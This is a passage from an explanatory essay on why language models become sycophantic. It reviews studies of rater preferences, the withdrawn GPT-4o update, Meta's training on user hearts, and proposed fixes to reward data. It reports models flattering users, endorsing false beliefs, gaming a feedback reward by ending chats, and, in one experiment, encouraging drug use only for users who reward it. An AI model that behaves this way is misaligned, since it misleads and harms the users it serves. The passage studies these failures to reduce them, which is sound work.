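The first large analysis of such data came from Anthropic, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices when the others stayed the same.

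Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. The analysis adjusts for quality only as far as GPT-4 could measure it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked whether the agreement was deserved. An AI grader judged whether the user's claims were valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also marked responses that agreed when they should have corrected the user, and responses that challenged a valid claim. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response had each quality than the rejected one.

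| Dataset | More agreeable | Unwarranted agreement | Unwarranted challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, raters preferred the more agreeable response by 15.1 points in HH-RLHF, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also rightly disliked unwarranted challenges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human raters teach models to flatter.

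The small figures for unwarranted agreement are less reassuring than they look, because in most pairs both responses agreed without warrant or neither did, so raters could not choose between them on that basis. In mixed pairs, where only one response did, that response won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena. In the worked example, praise won 57% of the time among targets. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs can shift reward between agreeing and correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data, so they could not test how large the effect would be. They also did not match the responses for quality.

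The results also do not clearly separate targets from observers. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A penalty among targets would produce this difference, but HH-RLHF's role-playing crowdworkers had the largest overall preference for agreement, and the datasets contain different requests and responses.

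Shapira and colleagues tested already trained reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistakes more often on those questions and less often on the others. So training a model against a reward model can reduce flattery where the rewards favour correction.

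Anthropic's researchers also asked five assistants of the time to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants were usually more positive if the user said they liked the piece or had written it, and more negative if the user said they disliked it. For Claude 2, this bias in comments on arguments grew during reinforcement learning.

That result comes close to the last step of the argument, since a model's judgments of a text came to depend more on what the user thought of it. But the measure rises whether a model becomes kinder about work that users like or harsher about work they dislike. The human part of the rewards came from crowdworkers, so authors hurt by criticism probably did not cause the change. Some other forms of sycophancy did not increase.

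### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a company training a model on users' ratings and getting a flattering model as a result. OpenAI described the new training signal, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and explained why it had released the update.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing one, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. The company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

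The trial could not have caught the problem reliably, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. If users mark down criticism, a model that has learned not to criticise them should get good ratings. A company needs some other measure, such as experts' judgments of whether the praise was deserved.

OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains unknown. The case does show that users can approve of a model that the company itself soon judges too flattering.

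### Training on users' reactions

Meta has published the comparison that is missing for GPT-4o, but with a different reaction, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Users add one to only about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

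Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores, from a reward model based on expert annotators' judgments, fell by 4% and 16%.

The trained chatbots wrote more cheerfully, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also tended to end conversations, because people often react to a farewell with a heart. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye when the user had shown no sign of leaving.

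This is good evidence that real users' reactions can change a model in ways its developers did not intend, but it is weak evidence about criticism. Han and colleagues did not measure how often the chatbots corrected people, and a missing heart does not mean that the user disliked the message. The reward model did sometimes penalise justified refusals, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it did little to protect corrections that people would find unwelcome.

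Training on user feedback can also teach a model to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. Some rewarded it for encouraging them and the rest for giving sound advice. The users' background descriptions contained hints about which kind they were.

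Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change.

The 62% threshold in the worked example assumes that the model cannot tell which users will mark down criticism. If it can, it will learn to praise nearly all of those users, however few they are, and criticise the others. A writer who mentions that she has been nervous about showing anyone her essay could receive praise that a more confident writer would not. The experiment shows that such targeting is possible, but not that it is common, because the researchers used another AI model to play the users and told it how to rate.

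### Other causes of flattery

A model can learn to flatter users even if nobody penalises criticism, because raters may share the user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. They showed crowdworkers, who did not know the subject well and could not look it up, one response that persuasively endorsed each misconception and another that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

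These crowdworkers had not expressed the mistaken beliefs, so they had no pride to protect. Their task was difficult because the researchers had chosen each endorsement as the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. But raters of ordinary responses also face subjects they do not understand, and an observer who cannot see the fault in an essay may sincerely prefer praise for it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that reward models could become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own requests, because they always share the misconceptions in those requests, but this has not been tested. Even if the suggestion is right, it would not explain why people rate as they do. Wounded pride would produce the same result as honest confidence, which leads people to doubt a critic even when they have no motive to.

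Raters may also like warmth, which critical answers often lack. The hearts in Han and colleagues' experiment mostly rewarded a cheerful tone. But warmth isn't the whole explanation, because in the experiments on personal disputes, a warm manner did not remove the affirming adviser's lead in rated quality.

A third possibility is that models become sycophantic before developers use any preference data. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict text, and in *supervised fine-tuning*, it then learns to imitate example conversations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small models whose makers had released the intermediate versions. Three separate tests measured whether the models yielded to a user's objections, agreed with a user's opinions, and validated a user in personal matters.

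After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for personal matters, the test closest to criticism of a user's conduct.

| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
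|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

These results are strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic with little contribution from preference training. Human ratings may still have contributed indirectly. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have copied habits that raters had instilled in those models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that larger models may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues had already found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. They argued that reinforcement learning would have removed it if the rewards had strongly discouraged sycophancy, but the sycophancy remained.

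Developers can introduce the same bias when an AI model replaces the human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness were to penalise responses that "challenge the user's position". They then trained a small model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. With values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

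Sycophancy also depends on the information a model has about its user. In the same study, a short profile of the user placed just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. This happened without any retraining, so changing the rating data would not directly remove the effect.

### Correcting the ratings

The most direct way to remove the penalty is to collect ratings from people whose work is not being judged. In the worked example, reducing the targets' share of comparisons from 75% to 25% raises the share of critical answers from 27% to 95%. But outsiders know less about what the user wanted. A stranger may mark down a comment for ignoring the essay's style when the writer had asked only about its argument. Outsiders can also prefer a persuasive falsehood, as the misconceptions experiment showed.

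Checking whether raters agree with each other is a poor substitute for changing who rates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that these checks do not remove a bias that many raters share. If most raters are targets, a developer who discards unusual ratings may discard the fair ones.

Another remedy is to ask for ratings later, when people know whether the advice was good. The writer might mark down a comment at first and be grateful for it once the prize judges make the same complaint. However, results take time and can mislead, since a good essay may lose to a better one. Many users will also never return to rate the advice.

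*RLHS* (2025) avoids waiting for the result by simulating it. A user might buy a product on a chatbot's advice, learn in the simulation whether it had the features she wanted, and only then rate the advice. This suits shopping better than essays, because a simulator can check a product's features, but simulating the result for an essay would require already knowing how good the essay was.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but satisfaction doesn't measure how well the advice turned out. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people continued to find the affirming system more helpful, so a flattering model may keep its users satisfied for some time.

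Developers can also ask separate questions about accuracy and tone, so that a rater can call a comment correct but unkind. This would help if people mainly dislike how criticism feels. It would help less with source derogation, because people who think less of a critic's competence will also rate the criticism as less accurate. The NeurIPS authors, for example, gave lower ratings for understanding to reviewers who recommended rejection.

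Scoring criteria separately makes a bias easier to find and reduce. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up scores on individual criteria, one of which is sycophancy. The researchers fitted it to preferences from Google's Gemma model, which had followed principles that discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. When they replaced this weight with a penalty, ratings of the same text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it. The result held for all three models they tried and for kinds of text not used in training.

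The remaining approach is to adjust the rewards without changing the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data so that agreement is not preferred too often in cases that call for correction. Developers would first have to identify those cases. Their AI grader matched the majority view of three people on 92% of test items, but on the preference data different AI graders agreed only moderately about which responses were too agreeable.

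Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it already was. If praise for the flawed essay counts as such an endorsement, that penalty is 0.3 units. It cancels the extra reward for praise, so the trained model criticises the essay 50% of the time, as the original did. The figure would be 5% without the penalty and 99% with unbiased ratings.

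To recover the 99%, a developer would have to add back the full 0.8 units that the targets took off. This works only because the example specifies the size of the penalty and which raters applied it. Suppose the developer also adds 0.8 units to every critical answer rated by observers, who applied no penalty. If an essay is sound, criticising it is the worse answer, and observers will rate it lower by, say, 0.5 units. The correction then puts the criticism 0.3 units ahead, and the trained model finds fault with the sound essay 95% of the time.

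A more careful developer would apply the correction only where criticism is warranted. Shapira and colleagues' penalty works this way, but it requires reliably detecting when a response endorses a mistake. They warn that neutral wording can be hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. For instance, a chatbot could learn to call a weak essay "ambitious" if the detector does not count that as praise.
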